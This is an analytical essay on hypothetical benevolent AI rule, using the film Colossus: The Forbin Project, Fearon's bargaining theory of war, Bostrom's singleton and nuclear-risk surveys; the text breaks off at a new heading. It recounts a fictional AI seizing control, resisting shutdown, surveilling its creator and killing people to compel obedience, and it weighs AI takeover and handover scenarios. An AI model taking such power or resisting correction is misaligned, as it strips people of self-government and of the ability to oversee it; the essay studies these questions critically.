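# Benevolent AI rule: peace and security against human freedom

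## What benevolent AI rule means, and the example of Colossus

Benevolent AI rule is a hypothetical form of government in which an artificial intelligence that aims at people's good makes and enforces the final decisions for humanity, and people cannot overrule or remove it. The main argument for it is security, since such a ruler could end war between states and take nuclear weapons out of human hands. It might also make people richer and healthier. The main objection is that people would stop governing themselves, perhaps permanently. The idea has a long history in science fiction and philosophy, and by late 2026 it had supporters among the people who build AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

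### The plot of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*

Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which James Bridges adapted from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, is a useful example because one speech in it contains both the offer of peace and the loss of freedom. Charles Forbin, an American computer scientist, has built Colossus, a machine that runs the nuclear defence of the United States and its allies. It sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor, behind a radiation barrier that stops anyone from tampering with it or switching it off. The designer Christopher Noessel notes in *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* that it can launch the American missiles but at first cannot aim them, and that over 100,000 sensors and communication devices give it access to the world's electronic traffic. The President announces on television that the defence of the free world now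 belongs to a machine without fear, hate or envy. According to Frame Rated's review, *Colossus*, he also hopes that peace will end famine and suffering and lead to "the human millennium".

Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. Both governments agree. The two machines begin with multiplication tables, move within hours to mathematics that no human can follow, and settle on a language that only they understand. The governments become alarmed and cut the link, and each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The Americans restore their side, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets restore theirs too late, and the American missile destroys a Siberian oil complex and a nearby town. TCM's *The Forbin Project* mentions only the town in its account of the toll, while Noessel's *Overview — Colossus* (2019) puts the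 dead in the hundreds of thousands. Both governments give the public a cover story.

From then on the machines act together and the humans conspire against them. Forbin flies to Rome to meet Kuprin, the scientist behind Guardian, and Soviet agents kill Kuprin on the machines' orders. Colossus has Forbin brought home and watches him around the clock. Forbin gets some privacy only by claiming that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress and bargaining with Colossus, which agrees to four nights a week. When an attempt to overload Colossus fails, the computer has two technicians executed. Meanwhile, Colossus has ordered the two governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control, and they use this work as cover to disarm the missiles.

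Colossus has been watching this too. Now calling itself World Control, it addresses the whole world in a broadcast and blows up one missile site in each country, killing thousands, as a punishment for interference. It offers humanity "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". It says that famine, overpopulation and disease will end under its absolute authority. People will complain of losing their freedom, it says, but it calls freedom an illusion and claims that obeying a machine hurts human pride less than obeying other humans. It predicts that people will in time defend its rule out of self-interest. It has also drawn up plans for a larger machine on Crete, whose 500,000 inhabitants will have to leave. It tells Forbin that he will come to love it, and he replies that he never will. Jones's novel ends less firmly, with the word "Never?".

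The President and the machine promise much the same future, down to the phrase about the human millennium, so the quarrel in the film is mainly about who decides and what the machine may do to people who refuse. According to Frame Rated, Sargent said he wanted the audience to begin by fearing that AIs would take over and to finish by fearing that they would not. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* finds the opposite message, that it is better to be "human and idiotic", even at the risk of nuclear war, than to give up autonomy to machines.

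### The terms

An AI ruler is an AI system that makes and enforces binding decisions for humanity and that people cannot overrule or remove. Colossus qualifies once the governments find that they can neither disconnect nor disarm it. A system that meets this definition is an AI ruler however few decisions it makes, but a system that ran every ministry on earth would not be one if a parliament could dismiss it.

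Such a ruler can come to power through a handover, in which people deliberately give an AI final authority over humanity's direction, or a takeover, in which the AI seizes that authority. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that people should hand over this authority. The film combines the two routes, as the American government knowingly and irrevocably gives Colossus control of its missiles, and Colossus then uses them to take control of everything else.

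A ruler is benevolent if it actually seeks the good of the people it rules, rather than only appearing to. A benevolent ruler could still misjudge an economy and cause a famine, and a ruler that cared nothing for people could keep the peace because wars damaged its power supply. A benevolent ruler could also be harsh. It is unclear whether Colossus is benevolent. Its builders gave it the aim of preventing war, and a machine with only that aim would have no reason to care whether the survivors were happy. Its broadcast suggests a wider aim, since it promises a cure for disease, which would do little to prevent war. However, Colossus wants obedience and has just killed thousands of people to get it, and the film ends before anyone can check whether the promise is sincere.

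A government is totalitarian if it accepts no limit to its authority, even over work, family, belief and friendship, and tolerates no independent organisations. An ordinary dictatorship monopolises political power but may leave people's private lives largely alone. An essay on the University of Southern California's Scalar site, *Colossus*, describes the broadcast as announcing a "totalitarian plan for peace and prosperity". That fits the authority Colossus claims, though Forbin is the only person the film shows living fully under it, with a fixed regimen and evenings he has to negotiate for. Benevolence and totalitarianism are independent, since a ruler could supervise every detail of life out of real concern for people, or leave their private lives alone out of indifference.

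Autonomy means directing one's own life by one's own judgement. A people can also have autonomy, when it runs its common affairs by its own judgement. Either kind can exist without the other. Under a mild AI ruler, a woman might choose her work, religion and husband as freely as she does now but have no say in how her country is run. Conversely, a self-governing people can vote to leave its members very little choice in how they live.

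Paternalism is interfering with people for their own good and against their own judgement. A police officer who stops a man from shooting his neighbour interferes with him for the neighbour's sake, and few people would call that paternalism. A ban on war mostly works the same way, because the victims of a bombing have not chosen it. Colossus, however, justifies its ban by saying that man is his own worst enemy and that it will restrain him. This treats humanity as a single person who has to be protected from himself, and leaves out the distinction between attackers and victims that ordinarily justifies using force. Whether an act of AI rule is policing or paternalism therefore depends on whom it protects, which can change from one order to the next.

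### What AI rule is not

An AI that only advises is not a ruler, even if people always take its advice. The draft essay *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decision-making and notes that either can happen without the other. A government might believe everything an AI tells it about a crisis but still make the decision itself. It might also let a system it does not much trust fire interceptor missiles because no human could react in time. The difference between an adviser and a ruler becomes less clear when officials can no longer judge the AI's advice and have forgotten how to manage without it, because they then have little practical ability to refuse it. But as long as people can refuse the advice and have that refusal take effect, the AI is still an adviser, and they can correct the arrangement if it goes wrong.

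A human dictator who uses AI is also a different case. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) opens his book *Life 3.0* with the story of the Omega Team, a group inside a company that builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it confined. The main system has no internet connection and can only send messages and documents to a computer that the team controls. The team secretly uses it to build a media business that takes in over $100 million a day within three months. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Tegmark considers in a later version of the story how a small group in control of such a machine could take over the world. Their subjects might find this hard to tell from rule by the machine, since the cameras and the orders would look alike. But the regime could change if its human masters gave the machine new orders, fell out among themselves or died, while an AI ruler need not be affected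 by any of this.

Finally, an AI that wants humans dead is not governing them. Colossus, by contrast, kills in order to be obeyed, and its threats work only if somebody survives to give in. An AI might also be indifferent to humans. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) imagines an AI called Tóngzhì that outgrows its android body and spreads into the material world. Bess writes that it might prove malicious or actively benevolent, but that it would perhaps more likely ignore people as people ignore the bacteria in their gut. Such an AI could do enormous harm, or none, without ever issuing a command. Arguments that advanced AI might exterminate or neglect humanity therefore bear on whether people would get a benevolent ruler, not on whether its rule would be good.

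### Degrees of rule

AI rulers can differ greatly in how much of life they decide. The narrowest kind is a guard, which prevents war and leaves law, taxation, schooling and every lesser quarrel to people. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* describes something similar among its 12 scenarios for a world after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the institute that Tegmark heads. In one, a superintelligence called the gatekeeper prevents anyone from creating another and otherwise interferes as little as it can. That single prohibition permanently holds back technological progress. A guard against war would also forbid little, but it would need enough force to defeat any army and enough information to know when one was preparing to move.

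A nanny prevents other grave harms too, such as engineered plagues or dangerous machines. The name comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who proposed a "powerful yet limited" AI to keep the planet under control while people work out how to bring about a good Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence improves itself beyond human understanding. The abstract of his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes a system with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers that could either delay the Singularity or prevent it permanently. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, the nanny would reinterpret its goals when humans prompted it to, and would yield control to another AI at a time fixed in advance. Such limits make it only partly an AI ruler, because people keep some control over it. The same page notes that Luke Muehlhauser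 and Anna Salamon object that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems involved in building a fully benevolent AI.

A ruler in the full sense directs the economy and intervenes in private life. Three of Tegmark's scenarios show how different such rulers can be. Under the benevolent dictator, everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The protector god is close to all-knowing and all-powerful and maximises human happiness, but it intervenes only in ways that let people feel in control of their own destiny. It hides so well that many doubt it exists. The zookeeper keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

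People could not remove the AI in any of the three scenarios. The zookeeper is an AI ruler but not a benevolent one, so keeping people alive is not enough to make an AI's rule good government. The protector god raises a harder problem because people feel autonomous while the AI holds the actual control. Anyone who thinks its subjects have lost something must explain what, given that they would not notice. Conn's summary mentions that most of the benevolent dictator's subjects approve of its rule, but approval is weaker evidence of good government when the ruler can shape what people hear and want.

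Colossus moves along this scale during the film. It begins as a guard with one task, and by the broadcast it is promising to end famine, disease and overpopulation. Ending overpopulation would be hard to do without some say in how many children people have. Nobody in the film authorises this wider role, and by the time Colossus claims it, people can no longer withdraw the authority they first gave it.

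### The questions a verdict depends on

Whether any of these rulers could be good depends first on whether the danger it guards against is real, and how large it is. The missiles in the film predated Colossus, but the actual Cold War ended without a nuclear war or an AI ruler, so the existence of weapons doesn't show that people need such a ruler. The ruler must also remove the danger rather than become its new source, as happens in the film, where the two machines that were supposed to prevent the use of nuclear weapons are the only ones to fire them.

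What people lose also matters, and it depends on the degree of rule and on what freedom means. A guard that never has to act might seem to take nothing from them, unless living under a power that could act at any time is already a loss. People may also be unable to tell whether the ruler is what it seems. The audience for the broadcast has only Colossus's word that plenty will follow obedience. If the arrangement disappoints people, they may not be able to undo it. Forbin sealed the mountain to keep enemies out, and the seal now keeps him out too. They may not have agreed to the arrangement either. An American president accepted a machine for missile defence and the Soviet government accepted another, but neither accepted World Control, and nobody asked the people of Crete about any of it.

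## How an AI ruler would stop war

Colossus frightens two governments into obedience, but that does not explain why governments should need a ruler to keep them from fighting. War destroys lives and property that both sides could have kept by agreeing beforehand to the terms the war eventually produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from reaching such agreements. He was writing about states, not AI, but his answer shows what an enforcer could change.

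### Why rational rivals fight

Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting also inflicts losses of cA on A and cB on B, in the same units. A can therefore expect p - cA from fighting, and B can expect 1 - p - cB. A prefers peace if its share is larger than p - cA, and B prefers peace if A's share is smaller than p + cB. Any split that gives A a share between those two figures is better for both states than war. The gap between the figures equals the combined losses from fighting, so such a split always exists.

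Fearon illustrates this with two sides dividing $100. Each side can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning, so war is worth $30 to each on average. Any division that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than war.

The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Fearon argues that governments can divide even a prize that looks hard to divide, such as a throne, by paying each other, trading one issue against another or taking turns. Nobody suggested in 1870 that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, which he attributes to convention and domestic politics.

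He thinks two other obstacles matter more. One is private information. If each side is certain of winning the $100, each values war at $80, and no split can give both that much. Governments could correct such errors by comparing what they know, but they have reasons to bluff and to keep secrets. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

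The other obstacle is that a state may be unable to commit to an agreement. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. States are in a similar position when striking first gives a large advantage.

### A worked example

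Commitment problems can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of four periods. B has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.2 chance from the second period on, because A is growing stronger. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 per period to the war, and the winner keeps the whole prize through the last period.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4 per period, or 1.6 over all four periods. If it waits, A can give it at most everything today, which is worth 1. From the second period, however, B could expect only 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1 per period from fighting, so A has no reason to give it more than that. The three later periods therefore add 0.3, and B attacks because peace would bring it at most 1.3, less than the 1.6 it expects from war.

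| Outcome over four periods | B receives | A receives |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Best peace A can credibly offer | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Equal split, guaranteed by an enforcer | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A also loses from the war. It would do better to give B 0.5 in every period, and it can promise to, but both sides know that A will be able to take nearly everything once B is weak. Fearon points out that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects A to attack. His version of the model has infinitely many periods and gives later ones less weight, but the reasoning is the same.

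An enforcer changes the outcome by holding A to the equal split. From the second period, A could expect 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7 per period from a war and 0.5 from the agreement, so attacking would gain it 0.6 over three periods. If A expects the enforcer to impose a penalty greater than 0.6 for attacking, A will keep to the agreement and B will have no reason to strike early.

Fearon finds some evidence of this logic in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise later. Robert Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power.

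Fearon deliberately leaves out of his model irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while their subjects suffer the harm. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly chance. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon concedes that if long wars continue because neither side can trust a deal, it is odd that so many end in negotiated settlements. An enforcer might therefore be unnecessary in some conflicts where trust looks impossible. In others, a threat that would deter a calculating government might not deter the actual one, and the enforcer would have to disarm it.

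### What an enforcer needs

The enforcer needs enough force to defeat any state or alliance. It would not have to own every weapon, and countries could keep their police. But an alliance with a reasonable chance of beating the enforcer could bargain with it, as A bargains with B, and the guarantee would be weaker.

An AI ruler also needs to know what states are doing. If it could measure both armies, it might also tell each government its real chances, which would remove the false confidence that preceded the war of 1904, provided both governments believed it. Better monitoring also allows milder punishment. In the example, the penalty has to exceed 0.6 if A is sure it will be detected, and 1.2 if A thinks it has an even chance of escaping detection.

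Somebody must also decide the terms of the peaceful settlement. In the example, both sides do better than they would in a war under any settlement that gives B between 1.6 and 2.4 over the four periods, and the model gives no reason to choose 2.0. Choosing a figure means deciding who gets the territory. An AI that banned war but refused to judge disputes would still settle them in favour of whoever held the land when the ban began. Even the narrowest guard would therefore find it hard to stay out of politics.

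Finally, defiance must have consequences. Colossus responds to it by blowing up missile sites and killing thousands of people, most of whom had no part in the plot. An AI that could disable the weapons or arrest the few officials who gave the orders would need far less violence. Unlike a human army, its force would have no compatriots to favour and no soldiers who might change sides. That makes its guarantee more reliable, but it also means no soldier could refuse an atrocious order.

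### From Hobbes to the singleton

The argument for an enforcer long predates Fearon's model. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes held that people with no common power over them are in a state of war even when nobody is fighting, because each has reason to fear the others and to strike early. Agreements alone cannot end this condition, since covenants without the sword "are but words". His remedy is for all of them to agree with one another to authorise a single sovereign. The sovereign is not a party to this agreement, so it cannot break it, and its subjects may not replace it. The subjects keep the right to defend their own lives, and they must obey only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

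An AI ruler would fit much of Hobbes's description of a sovereign, but Hobbes did not call for a world sovereign. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, and thought their rivalry more tolerable than war between individuals because kings protected their subjects' industry. Nuclear weapons weaken this argument, since a war between states could now destroy that industry too. His argument that individuals need a sovereign also relied on their rough equality, since even the weakest man can kill the strongest by stealth. States were never equal in this way, but nuclear missiles bring a small state closer to equality with a large one.

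The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. An AI ruler strong enough to prevent any challenge is therefore one kind of singleton.

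According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. He adds that a superintelligent singleton might guarantee security without behaving like a large bureaucracy, and that people might hardly notice it in daily life.

### Weapons that anyone could make

Fearon's sheriff deals with a small number of states. The task would be much harder if individuals could kill on the same scale. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and asks what happens if we draw a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew this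 in advance.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, might use such a weapon whatever the punishment.

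Deterrence cannot stop someone who does not mind dying, so the police would have to intervene before they act. Bostrom describes a scheme for this, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a name he says is deliberately Orwellian. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and audio to computers, where AI programs classify what the wearer is doing. The programs pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can ask for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be under continuous surveillance for less than 1% of world output. The figure illustrates what might become affordable and is not an estimate of today's cost.

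Surveillance within countries would not be enough, because a government might refuse to install it, and governments might have strong reasons to strike first with a new weapon. Bostrom therefore thinks that general protection would also require global governance strong enough to compel states. He doesn't say that an AI must provide it, and human officers would oversee the surveillance tags he describes. He thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. He leaves open whether the protection would be worth its dangers, and says that the strength of the case for it depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

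Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, went further in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (2019), a chapter in a collection on AI safety. Torres argues that new technologies are giving small groups unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars want states to respond with mass surveillance, but the same technologies also weaken states' ability to enforce the law. Torres concludes that the only plausible escape is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a new social contract. Torres might not defend this view today. Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023) introduces Torres as a prominent critic of ideas for improving the world that are popular in Silicon Valley.

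The weakness of states justifies rule by a superintelligence only if the alternatives fail. Vaccines, air filters and controls on laboratory supplies might improve as fast as the weapons do, and a highly capable AI might help states detect plots without ruling them. Torres's argument is strongest for a weapon that is cheap, easy to hide and impossible to defend against, and that appears after somebody has learned to build a friendly superintelligence, since a ruler built after the weapon would arrive too late.

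### The attempt of 1945 to 1948

The enforcer has a precedent in the first years of the nuclear age, though with humans in charge. After Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent a nuclear war. He wanted the United States and its allies to form one and press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. The argument depended on timing, because only the United States had the bomb and, like B in the worked example, it would lose its advantage later. In November 1948 Russell told an audience at Westminster School in London that the choice was between war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards, and submission. Newspapers took this as a call for preventive war. Russell replied that he had wanted to use the threat of war to obtain an agreement.

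The American government tried negotiation. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons before setting up controls, and that the veto remain.

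The United Nations commission backed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then blocked it, and by 1948 the commission had reported a deadlock. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

Mistrust and Stalin's own ambitions would have made any agreement difficult, but the order of steps was a problem in itself. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before they could check whether anyone else was building bombs. Setting up the enforcer was therefore a commitment problem too, with no enforcer yet to solve it. An AI might reduce the problem by making inspection faster and less intrusive, but governments would still have to accept the AI before it was strong enough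 to protect them.

Neither world government nor the nuclear war that Russell feared came about. Bostrom notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki and that only nine states have them. But he counts the Cold War as a failure of coordination, because the two sides built up about 70,000 warheads and states spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. The world got through seven decades without a nuclear war, so it did not need an enforcer to survive that period. This is weaker evidence that the danger was small, because people could only ask how large it was in a world that had survived.

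### Where the mechanism breaks

The period before an AI ruler takes power may be the most dangerous. A state about to build one is about to become much stronger than its rivals, and such sudden shifts make war attractive to the side falling behind. Zweibelson (2023), writing in a Marine Corps University journal, describes a "singleton paradox" in which an AI singleton might free the world from war or might start a catastrophic war between those who have one and those trying to build one. Building it jointly would reduce the danger, but would require the kind of agreement that failed in 1946.

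People might also revolt against the AI once it exists. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if humans and a generally capable AI were each vulnerable to the other, the result could be all-out war, and that human efforts to control the AI could help cause it. Each side would be afraid to let the other strike first.

A ruler too strong for anyone to attack would not have this problem, but nobody could force it to keep its promises. It would solve the commitment problem between A and B but create a larger one between itself and both of them. In Fearon's model, a side gets at least what it could expect from fighting. If people have almost no chance of defeating the AI, they can expect almost nothing from fighting it, and their power gives it no reason to leave them more than that. The equal split then depends entirely on the AI's benevolence.

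Errors would also spread further. Bostrom writes that if a singleton goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad". When a single country adopts a ruinous policy, others can overtake it, take in its refugees or show it a better way. None of this is possible if one ruler governs the whole world. A good singleton might reduce the danger by preserving different societies within it, but it would have to choose to.

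The enforcer's worst error would be to kill on the scale it was supposed to prevent. A world authority might keep nuclear weapons in case somebody tried to rebuild them, and a false alarm could then be fatal. Bostrom also considers human rulers whose AI police could crush any resistance and whose robots could do the work. Mass killing would no longer ruin the economy or cause a revolt, although he adds that these rulers would have less reason to kill because they would already be secure and rich. An AI ruler would lack the same restraints. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* similarly warns that governments fight and torture when they think their survival is at stake, and could do so with a superintelligent machine.

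Immanuel Kant raised an older objection in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought it better for separate states to live as rivals than for one power to absorb them all into a universal monarchy. He argued that laws lose their force as a government grows larger, and that a "soulless despotism" first stifles whatever is good in people and then collapses into anarchy. He thought a world republic was right in theory, but because states would not agree to one, he recommended a league of free states that would gradually spread.

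Kant's point about size may not apply to an AI. Distance and layers of officials weaken a human emperor's orders, but an AI might supervise a remote village as closely as its own headquarters. That would remove only Kant's reason for expecting the despotism to collapse. If he was right that such a government stifles people, a more efficient one could do so for much longer.

### Deterrence, treaties and verification

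States can also prevent war without a ruler by making it too damaging. In the worked example, suppose each side loses 0.3 per period from war instead of 0.1. Attacking now would give B 2.0 - 1.2 = 0.8. A can offer B as much as 1 today, so B prefers peace even if it gets nothing afterwards. Nuclear deterrence works roughly this way, provided each side can still retaliate after a first strike. The resulting peace is less fair than the enforcer's settlement, since A need offer only slightly more than 0.8 in total, while the equal split would give B 2.0. Deterrence also does little to prevent accidents. But it doesn't put anyone under a ruler they cannot remove, or require anyone to build a trustworthy AI.

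Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists the costs of peace among the reasons rational states might fight, alongside private information, broken commitments and indivisible stakes. A government that has to spend heavily on arms for decades to deter a rival may decide that one war would be cheaper.

Treaties can reduce arms without a ruler to enforce them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under mutual inspection. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. States have also cut the world's nuclear stockpile from its peak of 70,000 warheads to roughly 12,000. An AI could help with such treaties as an inspector, checking satellite images and factory records and reporting what it found, without a ruler's power to punish.

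Inspection works best against secret violations. It would not have helped B in the original example, where A breaks its promise openly once it is strong enough. For that case, Fearon mentions another remedy, which is to limit how far the balance of power shifts. A rising state may have good reason to give up some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals to make matching gains.

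None of these methods would reliably stop a small group that wanted to kill millions of people and did not fear retaliation. To guard against such groups, Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. He warns that these measures would cover only some threats. They are more promising for weapons that need rare materials or special equipment, which may be why, as far as anyone knows, only states have ever possessed nuclear bombs.

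## How large the gains in peace and wealth could be

An enforced peace is worth more if governments would otherwise be likely to fight a nuclear war. There are too few past cases to calculate that likelihood, so researchers ask people to estimate it.

### Estimates of nuclear risk

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far. Participants estimated how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. They included 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys. The study also had 401 members of the public answer a shorter version.

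| Group | Median estimate | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Respondents who gave high figures pointed to tension between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low figures pointed to the long success of deterrence. Some added that killing 10 million people would take an extensive attack on major cities.

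It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions settled within months, and Williams and her co-authors acknowledge that there is little evidence of accuracy over longer periods. The experts know more about the weapons, but people already worried about nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it. The experts also disagreed widely with one another. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe.

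A newer survey asked whether any nuclear weapon would be used, however few people it killed. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, questioned 447 specialists in strategy and forecasting for the Atlantic Council in late 2025. Of these, 78% expected no nuclear use within ten years, up from 52% in the previous year's survey. Someone who sees a 30% chance of nuclear use would still answer that they don't expect it, so these shares of respondents can't be read as probabilities. Such a large change in one year suggests that the answers depend heavily on recent news or on who took part.

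The physicist and Nobel laureate David Gross is more pessimistic. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026), he puts the chance of nuclear war at about 2% a year, twice what it was at the end of the twentieth century. He notes that nearly all the major disarmament agreements of the past 50 years have ended or lapsed, and that nine more states are considering nuclear weapons. His estimate is one scientist's judgement rather than the result of a model.

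An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists tries to set limits on the annual risk. It treats 10% as too high because the world had by then gone about 60 years under nuclear deterrence without anyone using the weapons, and the chance of that at 10% a year is about one in 550. It treats 0.1% as too low because present policies would then have to last about 1,000 years before disaster became likely, and the author would expect some ten crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis in that time, along with a hundred lesser ones. The lower limit is less convincing because it assumes that crises will keep coming at the old rate and that governments will learn nothing from them.

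### How annual risks add up

A small annual risk of nuclear war can become a large one over a lifetime. If the chance of a war is r each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 - (1 - r)^n.

| Annual risk | Over 20 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 1,386 |
| 0.25% | 4.9% | 11.8% | 22.1% | 277 |
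| 1% | 18.2% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 69 |
| 2% | 33.2% | 63.6% | 86.7% | 34 |

The first row roughly matches the median superforecaster's estimate, the second the median expert's and the last Gross's. Gross was talking about any nuclear war, and the other two about one that kills more than 10 million people, which explains part of the gap. Even so, these estimates make a nuclear war within a century anywhere from unlikely to nearly certain.

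Uncertainty about the annual rate of war makes the long-term risk lower than the average rate implies. Suppose somebody thinks that 0.05% and 2% are equally likely to be the true rate. The chance of war within a century is 4.9% at the lower rate and 86.7% at the higher one, so their overall estimate should be the average of those, 46%. Using the average rate of about 1% would give 64%, which is too high. Fifty years without a war would make the lower rate almost three times as likely as the higher one.

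An AI ruler should get credit only for removing risk that governments would not have removed themselves. Williams and her co-authors asked about six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and reviews of each country's safeguards against accidental launch. The median expert thought all six together would cut the risk by half, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. If a perfect enforcer reduced a 5% risk to zero, governments could have achieved half of that reduction without one. However, the experts gave the crisis network and the safeguard reviews only a 15% chance each of going ahead. An AI ruler therefore looks much better compared with what governments will probably do than with what they could do.

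An enforcer might also reduce nuclear risk while leaving the weapons in place. The median expert said a conflict between Russia and the United States with more than 500 deaths would roughly triple the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would more than double it. Such a war would also be a sign that relations had broken down, so these estimates don't isolate the effect of the war itself. But they suggest that preventing conventional wars between nuclear powers would remove a good part of the danger.

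### Whether civilisation would survive

Gross's estimate implies an even chance of nuclear war within about 35 years, a period he calls the "half-life of humanity". Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* takes this to mean a 50% chance that humans will be extinct by then. That follows only if any nuclear war would kill everyone, which few forecasters believe.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also organised the survey of nuclear experts, ran a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants that included separate questions on nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction. The median specialist gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 0.55% chance that they would cause extinction. For superforecasters the figures were 4% and 0.074%. About one in 15 nuclear catastrophes would therefore cause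 extinction by the specialists' figures, and about one in 54 by the superforecasters'. The specialist figures come from only a dozen or so people.

The main scientific disagreement is about how much soot from burning cities would rise high enough to cool the climate for years. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled how this soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests, and estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would rise that high. If Reisner and colleagues are right, a nuclear war would still be one of the worst events in history, but most countries outside the fighting could recover from it. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from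 existing, so even a small chance of it can be the main reason for an enforcer.

### Deaths in war

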